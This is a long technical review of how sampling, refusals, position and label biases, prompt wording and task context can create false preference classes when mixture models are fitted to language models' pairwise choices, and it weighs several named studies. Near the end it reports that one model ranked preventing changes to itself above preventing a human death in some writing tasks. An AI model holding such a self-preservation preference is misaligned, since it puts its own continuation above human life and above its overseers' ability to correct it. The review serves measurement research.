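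When a model reasons before it answers, temperature can change more than the scale of its preferences. As a simplified example, suppose the model begins its reasoning in one of seven ways, and the beginning determines the answer. One beginning has a probability of 0.4 and leads to B. The other six have a probability of 0.1 each and lead to A. At T = 1, the model chooses A 60% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the relative weights, giving 0.16 for B and 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 for A, so A's share falls to 27%. A temperature of 2 takes their square roots and raises A's share to 75% (own arithmetic). The model therefore favours B at T = 0.5 and A at the two higher temperatures, which the simple formula does not allow. Pooling answers from different temperatures could then produce classes with different rankings as well as different scales.

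The sum over reasoning texts has the same form as the mixture formula, with texts in place of classes. Within one reply, the text the model has already written acts as a hidden state. If the model begins by discussing the pedestrians' ages, the rest of the reply will probably follow from that.

Positing a class in a mixture model is a much stronger claim, because a class has scores for all 50 options and the same weight in every pair. A reasoning text concerns only the two options in the prompt, and when calls are separate, it isn't carried over to the next call, which may raise a different consideration. There is also no reason to expect a consideration to come up equally often for every pair. For example, each Moral Machine option in the study by Chawla and colleagues combines a type of pedestrian with a crossing signal, so a model may mention the law mainly when one of the two people is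 crossing illegally.

If a model uses different considerations for different pairs, its choices may not match any mixture of orderings. Suppose it chooses between A and B by age, between B and C by lawfulness, and between A and C by profession. If A wins on age, B on lawfulness and C on profession, the choices form a cycle, and the rates can be as high as 100%. A mixture can reproduce a cycle with equal rates for all three pairs only up to rates of 2/3. At higher rates, it will approximate the cycle with several classes, none of which will correspond to age, law or profession.

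It is also possible that a few considerations recur at steady rates and rank all the options consistently. The classes would then describe something real about how the model reasons. Chawla and colleagues used only the reasoning models' final labels, but they mention topic modelling of the reasoning texts as a way to validate their classes.

### Repeated draws are not always new evidence

Chawla and colleagues treated every valid reply as an independent trial, including repeated replies to the same prompt. Whether the repeated replies add information depends on how much they can vary and on what the researcher wants to learn.

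Under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common rule for choosing between models, extra parameters are justified only if twice the gain in log-likelihood exceeds their number times the logarithm of the sample size. If a mixture with 8 more parameters than a single class improves the log-likelihood by 3 units on 200 draws, twice the gain is 6 and the penalty is 8 × ln(200) ≈ 42, so the mixture clearly fails. Copying each draw 20 times raises twice the gain to 120 but the penalty only to 8 × ln(4,000) ≈ 66, so the mixture passes, and 11 copies would be enough (own arithmetic).

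The original gain was not even weak evidence for an extra class. In an ordinary statistical model, eight useless parameters improve the log-likelihood by about 4 units on average just by fitting noise, although the standard theory does not hold exactly for mixtures. A gain due to noise would have stayed small with 3,800 fresh draws, but copying answers multiplies any gain, including one due to noise.

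Repeated replies can be exact copies if the software reuses a random seed or returns a stored reply. A temperature close to zero has nearly the same effect, because every run of a prompt then gives the same answer. Suppose the model chooses A on five of the eight versions of a question and B on the other three, and the experimenter runs each version 20 times. The model then chooses A in 100 of 160 replies. This rate is more than three standard errors from one half if the replies are treated as 160 independent trials, but less than one standard error away if each version is treated as a single trial.

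At higher temperatures, many calls measure the win rate under one prompt precisely, but treating them as separate evidence about other wordings is the pseudoreplication that Lin describes. The usual correction replaces the number of replies n with

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of replies per prompt and ρ is the correlation between replies to the same prompt. With 200 prompts, 20 replies to each and a correlation of 0.5, the 4,000 replies carry about as much information as 381 independent ones. A correlation of 1 leaves 200.

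Holding out data at random doesn't solve the problem, because copies of the same reply can end up in both the training and test data. Chawla and colleagues avoided this by holding out whole pairs, with all their repeats, so duplicated replies can't explain why their mixture predicted better. But every wording still appeared in both sets. If one wording makes the model harsher on executives in general, for example, the training pairs with an executive help predict the held-out pairs with one, and a class that reflects the wording will predict well.

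### Refusals change both the scores and the classes

A language model that is equally inclined to choose A and B may refuse more often when it is about to choose B. Suppose it refuses half of those times and never refuses when it is about to choose A. Out of 100 calls, it chooses A 50 times, B 25 times and refuses 25 times. An analyst who drops the refusals finds that the model chose A in 50 of the 75 valid replies, or 67%.

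The general formula shows when this adds classes. If the model refuses a share r(i) of the times it would choose i, and a share r(j) of the times it would choose j, the log-odds in the remaining replies are

gap + ln(1 − r(i)) − ln(1 − r(j))

If each option's refusal share r is the same in all its pairs, dropping refusals only shifts the option's score by ln(1 − r), so B loses 0.69 in the example. The data still fit one Bradley–Terry class perfectly, but the scores combine preference with reluctance to answer. A model that often refuses to sacrifice children will seem to favour children more strongly than it would have if it had always answered.

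Refusals can add classes when the refusal share differs between pairs. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the model refuses 80% of the times it would choose A over C but never refuses otherwise. Among valid replies, A's rate over C falls from 0.88 to 0.60, while the rates for A over B and B over C stay at 0.73. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A's rate over C to be at least 0.73, so the valid replies violate it by 0.13 (own arithmetic).

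Any claim about what the model would have chosen is an assumption, because a refusal doesn't reveal a choice and there may not have been one. The data only limit A's possible share. In the first example, A's share without refusals could be anywhere from 50%, if every refusal replaced a choice of B, to 75%, if every refusal replaced a choice of A. A researcher can report this range without assuming anything about the refusals. If a second class is necessary at one end of the range but not at the other, the evidence for it depends on what is assumed about the missing answers.

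The other common methods are to treat each refusal as a coin flip or to record it as a third answer. The table compares the three methods for the indifferent model and for a model that refuses 60% of the time, regardless of which option it would have chosen, and chooses A 88% of the time when it answers.

| | Refuses half of its choices of B | Refuses 60% of the time regardless |
|---|---|---|
| A's rate without refusals | 0.50 | 0.88 |
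| Refusals dropped | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Refusals as coin flips | 0.625 | 0.65 |
| Refusals as a third answer | 50% A, 25% B, 25% refusal | 35% A, 5% B, 60% refusal |

Dropping refusals recovers the true rate when they are unrelated to the choice. Replacing them with coin flips does harm in that case, because it pulls the rate towards one half. If the second column describes the pair with the widest gap, and the neighbouring pairs have rates of 0.73 and no refusals, coin flips create a violation of 0.08 that dropping the refusals would have avoided. In the first column, neither method recovers the true rate.

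Recording refusals as a third answer keeps all the information, but it can create a "refuser" class when refusals cluster within sessions. Suppose the model declines the first question and then all the others in 30% of sessions, and follows a single ordering in the other 70%. A mixture model will correctly find two classes, but the refuser class has no ordering, so it would be a mistake to count it as a second set of preferences.

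The refusal category also depends on how researchers sort the replies. *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options* (Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues, 2026) uses a single "none" category for refusals, for replies that name several options, and for replies that combine the number of one option with the text of another. Human annotators put 10% of replies to a personality questionnaire in this category, 3% of replies to school science questions, and 22% of replies to a harder set of exam questions. These questions were not moral dilemmas. Much of the category may consist of muddled answers, so a "refuser" class found in such data could be a product of formatting errors.

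A simple text-matching rule performed better than the trained classifiers in that study. It looks for words from each option in the reply, picks the option with the best match, and returns "none" if nothing matches or two options tie. By this rule, "I cannot choose to sacrifice the child" would count as a vote to sacrifice the child if the reply named nobody else. This error adds wins to the option that the model declined to choose. Chawla and colleagues asked for a structured label, which makes the error less likely.

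They justify the coin-flip term by noting that language models often refuse hard dilemmas and may say that they are picking at random. But they discard every reply without a valid label before they fit the model, so the term can describe only replies that still name someone, not outright refusals. Each class also has a single coin-flip rate for all pairs, even though the refusals they describe are especially common in difficult ethical cases. If coin flips are concentrated in the hard pairs too, that rate will be too low for those pairs and too high for the easy ones, and an extra class may account for part of the difference.

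### Earlier answers in the same session

A hypothetical model has no preferences among five options. It answers questions about all ten pairs in one session, and the lower-numbered option always comes first. It answers the first question at random. On each of the other nine, it has a 90% chance of choosing the option in the same position as its first choice.

About half of the sessions will mostly favour the lower-numbered options, and the other half will mostly favour the higher-numbered ones. Across all sessions, each option in a pair is chosen half the time. Fitting a mixture model will give two equally weighted classes, with the rankings 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Over 100 sessions, twice the gain in log-likelihood is at least 520, compared with a BIC penalty of about 35 for the five extra parameters (own arithmetic). The same two classes will also appear in new sessions, because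 the language model will copy its earlier answers there too.

Every session here uses the same prompt and option order, unlike in the earlier example with two orders, so matching the classes to the experimental conditions would reveal nothing. A habit of switching sides after every answer would also produce two classes, with patterns that depend on the sequence of questions.

Randomising the option order separately for each question and each session removes the problem if the model copies the side it chose earlier, but not if it copies the content of its answer. A model might spare the younger pedestrian in the first question by chance, then keep sparing younger pedestrians to stay consistent. The resulting classes would be easy to interpret, and each session would follow one ordering, but that ordering would come from a random first answer that remained in the conversation. An experimenter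 could check for this by writing the first answer into the conversation and seeing whether later answers follow it. Separate calls avoid carry-over, so it cannot explain the classes Chawla and colleagues found.

### How the number of classes depends on the model and the sample

Each extra class described so far has had a cause in the data. Statisticians have also proved that common methods can overestimate the number of classes even without such a cause, and that slightly wrong assumptions make this problem worse.

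One popular method is the Dirichlet process mixture, which allows an unlimited number of classes. Its concentration parameter controls how likely the model is to add a new class. Analysts count only the occupied classes, those with at least one observation assigned to them. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, prove that this count is not a consistent estimate. Even if the data come from exactly t classes of the form the model assumes, the probability of t occupied classes given the data does not converge to 1 as the sample grows.

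The theorem has two conditions. First, the prior must not too heavily penalise moving one observation into a class of its own. Second, for some fixed share of the observations, that move must not reduce the likelihood by more than a constant factor. The first condition holds for any Dirichlet process with a fixed concentration parameter. The second holds whenever an observation can take only finitely many values, each with a positive probability under the model. The observations need not be independent. Pairwise choices can take only finitely many values if each observation records both the pair and the winner. With 50 options, for example, there are 2,450 possible observations.

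For a given number of classes, the prior puts most of its weight on very unequal divisions of the observations, in which at least one class is tiny. It therefore only slightly penalizes splitting off a single observation into its own class, so samples from the posterior often contain a few tiny extra classes beside the main ones.

*Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to several priors with a maximum number of classes. If the maximum is five and the true number is three, the posterior probability of three occupied classes still does not converge to 1. Chawla and colleagues used a Dirichlet process with a fixed concentration parameter, truncated at five classes. This prior is similar to those covered by the extended theorem but is not one of them.

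Tiny classes would have little effect on the results of Chawla and colleagues, who report an "effective" number of classes rather than a count of occupied ones. This number is the exponential of the entropy of the class weights. It equals 1 when one class has all the weight and 5 when five classes share it equally. Two classes with weights of 99.9% and 0.1% give only 1.008. The number can be near 5 only if all five classes have substantial weight, so Miller and Harrison's theorem can't explain the highest estimates.

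Duplicate classes can distort this measure more. Alamichel and colleagues describe a theorem by Rousseau and Mengersen about mixtures with too many classes. If the Dirichlet prior on the weights has small enough parameters, the surplus classes lose their weight as the data grow. With large parameters, they become copies of real classes and take some of their weight. A class that splits evenly into two identical copies raises the effective number from 1 to 2 without adding an ordering. One repair is to merge similar classes and remove very small ones after fitting the model, a method that Alamichel and colleagues extend to mixtures with a maximum number of classes. Another is to estimate the concentration parameter instead of fixing it. Alamichel and colleagues cite a proof that this makes the estimated number of classes consistent under mild assumptions, although Miller and Harrison had earlier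 conjectured that it could remain inconsistent.

All these results assume that the classes have the right form. If they do, a prior that allows any finite number of classes finds the right number. In *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) prove that if the form is wrong, then under some conditions the posterior probability of any particular number of classes falls to zero as the sample grows, even with such a prior. The observations must be independent and come from a distribution that no finite mixture in the model matches exactly, but that such mixtures can approximate arbitrarily closely. The prior must give some probability to these close mixtures. The family of classes must also be continuous and identifiable, and extreme parameter values must produce extremely flat or extremely concentrated distributions.

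The proof uses the fact that the posterior moves closer to the true distribution as data accumulate. For any k, mixtures with at most k classes stay at least some fixed distance from that distribution, so their posterior probability goes to zero.

In simulations by Cai, Campbell and Broderick, the estimated number of classes kept growing as the sample grew, even when only 1% of the data came from a distribution of the wrong shape. With gene data from mouse brain cells, the model found the known number of cell groups in a sample of 100 cells but found more in larger samples, so the result at 100 cells gave no sign of the problem.

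Their theorem does not carry over directly to a table of pairwise choices. With 50 options and single calls, the table consists of 1,225 win rates. By Carathéodory's theorem, any table that a mixture can produce exactly needs at most 1,226 classes. Beyond that number, the same table has many decompositions, so the identifiability condition fails. The bound also limits how many classes a poor fit can require. Miller and Harrison point to the same obstacle for data with finitely many possible values, where mixtures may be identifiable only up to some number of classes.

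The version of the theorem for a capped number of classes is more relevant. Cai, Campbell and Broderick prove that if the assumed form of the classes is wrong and the best approximations use every class allowed, the posterior probability of the maximum number of classes converges to 1. They assume that the posterior settles on these approximations and ask researchers to verify this in each application. In their example, the data came from two classes whose shape differed from the assumed one, and the prior allowed one to six classes. As the sample grew, the estimate moved to six.

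This mechanism is plausible but unproven for pairwise choices, because the theorem also needs identifiable classes, and the guarantee described earlier covers mixtures of two Bradley–Terry classes, not five. The mechanism requires only that each extra class bring the fitted win rates a little closer to the actual ones. A position lock on a few pairs, a top-p cut-off or selective refusals could each leave errors in the fitted win rates that extra classes would reduce.

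The more replies a study collects, the smaller the improvement in fit needed to justify another class. With 50 options, each extra class in the model of Chawla and colleagues adds 51 parameters: 49 free scores, a rate of coin flips and a weight. If a class corrects win rates near one half by about 5 percentage points, BIC favors adding it at roughly 46 replies per pair, compared with about 265 for a correction of 2.2 points (own arithmetic). These figures are only a rough guide because Chawla and colleagues relied on their prior rather than BIC. Still, the same language model could have two classes in a small study and four in a large one.

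Some of their estimates are close to the maximum of five. The effective number is 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the Moral Machine questions, with a 95% interval from 4.86 to 4.91, and 4.86 for OLMo 3 7B on questions about city populations. Such narrow intervals assume that the statistical model is correct and that every reply is independent. Estimates this close to the maximum could also rise if the maximum were higher, so they are hard to interpret as counts of orderings. However, eight of the 28 fits to language models settled on a single class, so the method does not always use all the classes available.

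Chawla and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data from the same kind of mixture that they fitted. Their main simulations had one, two, three or five true classes, and they report good recovery for up to four classes and worse recovery for five. Recovery failed when coin flips dominated the data or when many classes had similar scores. None of these simulations combined a single ordering with position bias, mixed temperatures or selective refusals, so it is unknown how often the method turns such artifacts into classes.

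## Experiments that measure the artifacts

Artifacts can produce false classes only if they are strong enough to change the win rates in real language models. Several teams have measured their strength by changing the order, labels, wording or setting of a question while keeping the options the same. None fitted a mixture model, so their results show how large the distortions are but not how many extra classes they would cause.

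### Position locks that look like neutrality

In July 2026, Won and colleagues put their 18 dilemmas to nine models from five companies. Each dilemma sets two values against each other, such as candour and care. The prompts were in Korean and asked for a single letter. Every model answered each dilemma 40 times, 20 times with the labels one way round and 20 times with them swapped. From the share P of answers that favoured one designated option, the researchers calculated an index of commitment:

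extremity = average over the dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|

The index is 1 if a model always picks the same option in each dilemma, and 0 if it splits its answers evenly in all of them. Counterbalancing the option order gives a model in a position lock a score near 0, although a low score is usually taken to mean that a model is neutral or undecided. Won and colleagues therefore also counted the dilemmas in which a model's most frequent letter was the same in both option orders.

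DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered "B" 95% of the time and counted as locked on all 18 dilemmas, but its extremity was only 0.06, which looks like almost perfect neutrality. Claude Opus 4.8 had an extremity of 0.34 and 11 locked dilemmas, and Claude Sonnet 5 had an extremity of 0.48 and nine locked dilemmas. The other six models had extremities between 0.77 and 0.95 and no more than four locked dilemmas each.

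Across the nine models, the correlation between extremity and the locked share is −0.986. Won and colleagues call this structural and do not count it as a finding. A fully locked dilemma adds almost nothing to the extremity index, so a model that locks on a share L of the dilemmas can't score much above 1 − L. For Opus this limit is 0.39 and the actual score is 0.34. The two measures would therefore move in opposite directions in almost any set of models. The dilemmas where the letter changed with the content are more informative. Opus had an extremity of 0.62 on its seven such dilemmas and Sonnet had 0.87 on its nine, so neither model looks neutral there.

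An indifferent model with no favourite letter would also appear locked on some dilemmas. In 20 fair coin tosses, heads wins with probability 0.412, tails wins equally often, and the rest are ties. Two separate sets of 20 tosses therefore have the same winner with probability 2 × 0.412² = 0.339. At this chance floor, an indifferent model would look locked on about six of the 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek looked locked on all 18, far above the floor. An indifferent model would match or exceed Opus's 11 about 1.7% of the time and Sonnet's nine about 12% of the time, so Won and colleagues treat Sonnet's lock as undetermined.

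The case for Opus is weaker than the case for DeepSeek. A simple correction for testing nine models raises 1.7% to about 15% (own arithmetic). However, the floor assumes indifference on every dilemma. Opus had clear preferences on some of them, so it would look locked by chance less often, which makes its 11 locks harder to attribute to chance.

### How access to the model changes the lock

Won and colleagues then asked the three lowest-scoring models the same questions in other ways. They had first tested Claude through Claude Code, a command-line program that adds its own instructions to each request, whereas the direct interface sends only the researcher's prompt.

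| | Original client | Direct interface | Direct interface, reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, locked share | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Opus 4.8, extremity | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Sonnet 5, locked share | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Sonnet 5, extremity | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, locked share | 1.00 | no reading | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, extremity | 0.06 | no reading | 0.63 |

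(DeepSeek returns an empty reply through the direct interface if it has no room to reason.)

For Opus, the table gives little evidence that reasoning removes the lock. The large jump in extremity came with the change of client, and reasoning was off both before and after. Allowing reasoning then lowered the number of locked dilemmas from seven to four, but seven is close to the six that chance would produce, and the exact figures depend on how the count treats ties. Even at the highest effort setting, Opus reasoned on only 127 of 720 draws, and on nine of the 18 dilemmas it never reasoned.

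Results from a later model, Claude Opus 5, also call for caution. When Won and colleagues raised its effort setting step by step on English versions of the dilemmas, the share of answers with reasoning rose from zero to 22%. The locked share never exceeded one dilemma in 18, even at the lowest setting. With Korean prompts, the same model reasoned on 68% of draws and still looked locked on three dilemmas. These results don't show that reasoning is useless against a lock, and it may well have been decisive for DeepSeek. But the client and the prompt language seem to matter at least as much for the Claude models.

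GPT-5.5's choices also depend on the client used to access it. Its choice rates differed by 0.008 on average between one client and the direct interface, but shifted by about 0.25 through another client. A researcher who pools replies from several clients could find preference classes that reflect the client software.

Position lock can't explain some disagreements between models. When the data weight both option orders equally, a model that always picks the same position chooses each option about half the time, so the lock can't make two models favour opposite options by a wide margin. GPT-5.5 and Grok-3 took opposite sides on ten dilemmas even after Won and colleagues discarded every rate within 0.1 of one half.

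### Locks that hide a preference

A model locked to one slot may still prefer one of the options. Yin and colleagues tested for such preferences by comparing answers at two temperatures. If a model chooses the same option in both orders at a temperature of 0, they call the preference robust. If it instead chooses the same slot, they ask again at a temperature of 1 and pool the answers from both orders. If the pooled rate of choosing a given option differs from one half, the model has a "fragile" preference, which the order can override. A rate of one half indicates indifference.

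They applied this to 12 pairs of paint colours, one for each model and quality tier, with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, and asked each question 50 times per order. At a temperature of 0, the models chose the same slot at least 98% of the time for all 12 pairs. At a temperature of 1, eight of the 12 showed a statistically significant preference. Most of the apparent ties at temperature 0 therefore hid a real difference in score, and they could distort a pooled table in the ways described earlier.

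Yin and colleagues chose pairs in which neither colour consistently beat the other, which is where we expect order to matter most, so the 98% is not an estimate of how common locks are. The three models are also old and fairly small.

In their résumé experiment, order affected choices much more than gender did. GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in its favoured slot 93.6% of the time when both candidates had the same gender, and 92.8% when their genders differed. Names also influenced choices. Claude 3 Haiku picked "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, even though the researchers had paired each name with each résumé. If a study always attaches an irrelevant detail, such as a name, to the same option, swapping the order won't remove its effect.

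### Order, label and question together

Position and label usually change together, so it is hard to know which one a model is following. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, varied them separately. They showed GPT-4 three sets of items, for example three sets of five countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. Each of 180 such triplets appeared in 32 versions, which combined five changes:

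- letters or symbols as labels
- the order of the labels
- the order of the sets
- "closer" or "farther" in the question
- a request for an explanation, or an instruction to give none

An unbiased model would pick the first option half the time and "B" over "C" half the time. GPT-4 picked the first option in 63% of cases and "B" in 74%. When the labels were letters, position had little influence. The published averages imply that GPT-4 chose "B" about 78% of the time when it came first and 71% when it came second (own arithmetic, assuming equal numbers of valid replies). When the labels were the symbols "%" and "*", position had more influence than the label. GPT-4 chose the first option 73% of the time and "%" only 54% of the time.

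The random letters that Chawla and colleagues used as labels may have reduced label bias but strengthened order bias. Brucks and Toubia cite other work in which GPT models showed a stronger order bias with uncommon letters such as N, R and S than with A, B and C. The effect also depends on the model, since unusual labels reduced neither bias in Llama 3.1.

The wording of the question also changed the bias. GPT-4 picked the first option 70% of the time when asked which set was closer, but 56% when asked which was farther. Asking for an explanation weakened the bias toward the first option in GPT-4 and strengthened it in GPT-3. GPT-4's bias was worst in the most ordinary version, which labelled the sets A, B and C in that order and asked which was closer. It answered "B" in 92% of those cases. A single bias term fitted to replies from all 32 versions would leave much of this variation unexplained,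 and a second preference class could account for some of it.

Brucks and Toubia told the models that the order and labels were random, but this did not help. Averaging over all combinations removed the order and label biases from the overall rates but, like counterbalancing, it does not correct the shape of a win-rate table. Their main results come from a 2023 version of GPT-4 at a temperature of 0 on one kind of similarity task, so the exact percentages may not apply to moral choices or to current models.

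### A label bias that looks like moral values

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, show how a bias towards a label can look like a set of values. They repeated an earlier Moral Machine study of LLaMa2-7B-chat, a small Meta model, using 50,000 scenarios. When they used the earlier study's labels for the two options, "Case 1" and "Case 2", their results were almost identical to the published ones. For example, the model seemed to favour the elderly over the young and passengers over pedestrians.

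Oh and Demberg then renamed the options "(A)" and "(B)". In almost every case, the model now either chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and its apparent preferences on the nine moral dimensions almost entirely reversed. They also kept the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" but put "Case 2" first, and the model strongly favoured "Case 1", whatever it described.

A label bias alone creates an apparent moral preference only when some kinds of victim appear more often under one label than the other, as they did in the earlier study's generated scenarios. Suppose the option that spares the young is "Case 1" in 60% of scenarios. A model that always answers "Case 1" then spares the young 60% of the time, and one that always picks the second option spares them 40% of the time. If renaming the labels switches a model from always picking the first option to always picking the second, its moral preference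 appears to reverse even though age never affected its answers. Fitting a mixture model to the pooled replies could then produce two classes with seemingly opposed moral views.

When Oh and Demberg generated a balanced set of scenarios, some models no longer showed significant preferences on several dimensions. Chawla and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, which protects against this imbalance as long as valid replies are also balanced. Severe label biases still occur in models newer than LLaMa2-7B. In 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered "B" almost every time.

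### Paraphrases, instructions and personas

Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, measured how much of a model's answer depends on a prompt's intended content and how much on its form. They gave two personality questionnaires to 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each model played one of five personas (short descriptions of invented people) and rated statements on a five-point scale.

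The researchers used five wordings each of the persona description, the instruction and the statement, and five sets of answer symbols, such as 1 to 5 or A to E. Combining these gives 625 prompts for each persona and statement, or 3,125 for each statement across the five personas. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so random sampling played no part. They measured the difference between two sets of probabilities by how far probability has to move along the scale to turn one set into the other. If all of it moves from "agree" to "strongly agree", the distance is 1. Changing only the form of the prompt could move answers by up to about one point.

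They then divided the variation among the 3,125 versions into a part explained by the persona, a part explained by the form of the prompt, and an unexplained remainder. The artifact share is the part explained by form as a percentage of the explained variation. Even in models with 14 billion parameters, this share exceeded 50% for many statements in the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality test. On the Short Dark Triad, which measures traits such as narcissism, the median share was between 80% and 100% for most models.

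These shares are easy to overread because they leave out unexplained variation. In a hypothetical case where the persona explains 10% of the variation and the form of the prompt explains 30%, the artifact share is 75%, even though 60% of the variation remains unexplained. The share also depends on the choice of personas. Five people with very different personalities would have produced a larger persona effect and a lower artifact share. Schwager and colleagues suspect that their descriptions contained too little information about the relevant traits, especially the dark ones. If so, the model had no good basis for an answer, and a strong effect of prompt form isn't surprising. The percentages also don't carry over to studies such as that of Chawla and colleagues, which usually compare options without giving the model a detailed persona.

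The relative effects of the changes are probably more useful. In almost all the models, changing the instructions or answer symbols altered the answers more than paraphrasing did. Qwen models were most sensitive to the instructions and Llama models to the symbols. Larger Llama and Qwen models were more stable than smaller ones, but larger Ministral and Gemma models were less stable. Some changes barely affected Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models, which Schwager and colleagues attribute to a failure to process the content at all.

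None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, and all ran with reasoning switched off. The researchers had no human comparison group, so it is unclear how much of this instability people would share. They also did not reverse the order of the answers, so they did not measure the effect of option order, one of the best-known artifacts.

*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used a design much closer to a preference study. Five recent models chose between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities. For each kind of option, each model saw 200 pairs in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question, making 20,000 choices. A language model generated the wordings by repeatedly paraphrasing "Which of these two names do you prefer?"

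For each of the 50 versions of the question, the researchers calculated how often options with a certain feature won, such as being the larger number, starting with a vowel or appearing first. If wording made no difference, these rates would vary only through sampling noise. In all 21 combinations of feature and option type in the main analysis, the rates varied more than sampling noise would explain, with p below 0.001. Some wordings strengthened a preference, while others weakened or reversed it. The variation was greatest for numbers.

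At least one of the 50 questions was not a true paraphrase. It asked "which one would you put first?", and the model overwhelmingly chose the name that came first in the alphabet. A person might also read that question as a request to sort the names, so the wording changed the task. "Please identify your preferred option among these two names" also produced unusual results at times, even though it does not seem to change the task.

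Blumer and colleagues also found that position bias varied widely with the kind of option. GPT-5 Mini chose the first option 51% of the time for names, 48% for numbers and 39% for cities. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it 82% of the time for names and 63% for numbers. If an analyst pooled the three kinds of option, a single bias term per model, as in *DIAL*, would miss these differences.

Their design can't show whether wording produces false classes. The 200 pairs form one large ring in which each option meets only two others, so no three options are all compared with one another and strong stochastic transitivity can't be tested. However, questions that pushed a model towards the first option for names tended to do the same for cities, so the push comes at least partly from the question. A mixture model can turn a stable difference between questions into a class, so this result suggests that wording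 may produce false classes.

### The task around the question

Language models usually face choices within some other task, rather than as direct questions about their preferences. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, using five models and more than 1.2 million choices. The models made each choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. They could write up to 768 tokens (short pieces of text) before choosing.

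In the researchers' first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were factual, such as life expectancy. For each trait, the researchers used a statistical test to check whether two contexts led to different choices across the 105 pairs of countries. For Llama-3.3-70B only, they also ran the test on paraphrased prompts and different temperatures.

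| What changed | Significant tests | Share | Expected if nothing changed (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 22 of 60 | 37% | 3 |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 10% | 1.5 |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% | 7.5 |

The last column matters because a test at the 5% level gives a positive result one time in 20 even when there is no effect. The temperature result is what we would expect if temperature never changed the direction of the choices, which fits the view that it mainly changes their scale. If paraphrasing had no effect and the tests were independent, three or more of the 30 paraphrase tests would be positive about 19% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that paraphrasing had an effect, but 30 tests are too few to rule out a moderate one. Context clearly had an effect. Across all five models, 37% of the comparisons between contexts were again significant, ranging from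 15 of 60 for Llama-3.1-8B to 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The second experiment used 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money and changes to the AI itself. It had 1,225 pairs, which made it as large as the Moral Machine experiment of Chawla and colleagues. Trhlik and colleagues used the same type of model as Mazeika and colleagues to fit a separate set of scores for each context. The broad ranking hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

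The ratio of two scores works as an exchange rate, for example between money and lives. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided the largest exchange rate across the five contexts by the smallest. The median was 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the average of the five models' medians was 2.47. Multiplying all scores by the same factor leaves these ratios unchanged, so a difference in consistency alone can't explain the result. Noise can explain some of it, because the largest of five uncertain estimates always exceeds the smallest. If each estimate had a random error of 10%, the typical ratio would be about 1.26 even with no context effect (own arithmetic). Comparing two contexts at a time gives a smaller typical ratio, 1.55.

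These shifts may not be artifacts, since a change of task can justify a different ranking. A model that makes the same adjustment every time has a real preference that depends on the context. The shifts do follow a regular pattern, with all five models ranking countries in the Global South relatively higher when writing a video script and countries in the Global North relatively higher when they had no task.

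A context-bound preference can't explain why answers to factual questions changed. A country's life expectancy does not depend on who is reading, yet 31% of the context comparisons on factual traits were significant, compared with 40% on subjective ones. The countries may have been so close that small influences changed the answer, and the same could be true of some of the subjective shifts. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's own preferences change or only its prediction of what the user expects.

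It seems best to treat the larger and more regular shifts as context-bound preferences, though some of the smaller ones are artifacts. Neither kind is evidence of several preference orderings within one context. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to itself above preventing one human death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts. If a researcher pooled these replies without recording the task, a mixture model fitted to them could produce a minority class that ranks self-preservation above human life. The data would support only the narrower claim that this ranking appears in certain writing tasks.

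Leaving out the task does not solve the problem, because choices made without a task differed from the others about as much as choices in most of the writing tasks did. In the utility experiment, only choices in the Reddit post task differed more.

### Refusals that depend on the setup

In Won and colleagues' experiments, Opus 4.8 refused to choose on 74 of 720 draws (10.3%) through the direct interface. The stated reason was typically that a single letter would distort a judgement that depended on the situation, or that the decision was not the model's to make. Opus 4.8 never refused through Claude Code, and the other three Claude models never refused through the direct interface.

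To find the cause, the researchers added a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's question) typical of those used for AI agents. In this run, Opus refused 85 of 720 times without the prompt and never with it. Nothing else had changed, so the system prompt must have removed the refusals.

The system prompt also changed the choices. The choice rate in each dilemma moved by an average of 0.17 for Opus and 0.13 for Sonnet, which had no refusals to remove. Some of this is noise, since two sets of 40 fair coin tosses would differ by about 0.09 on average (own arithmetic). Part of the Opus shift could also come from former refusals that now counted as choices. The generic prompt did not reproduce Claude Code's pattern of answers, so that program's specific effect remains unexplained.

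Whether a model refuses depends on both the pair of options and instructions that the researcher may never see. If a study combines replies from two clients, one of which suppresses refusals, that client will supply a larger share of the answers to hard dilemmas than to easy ones.

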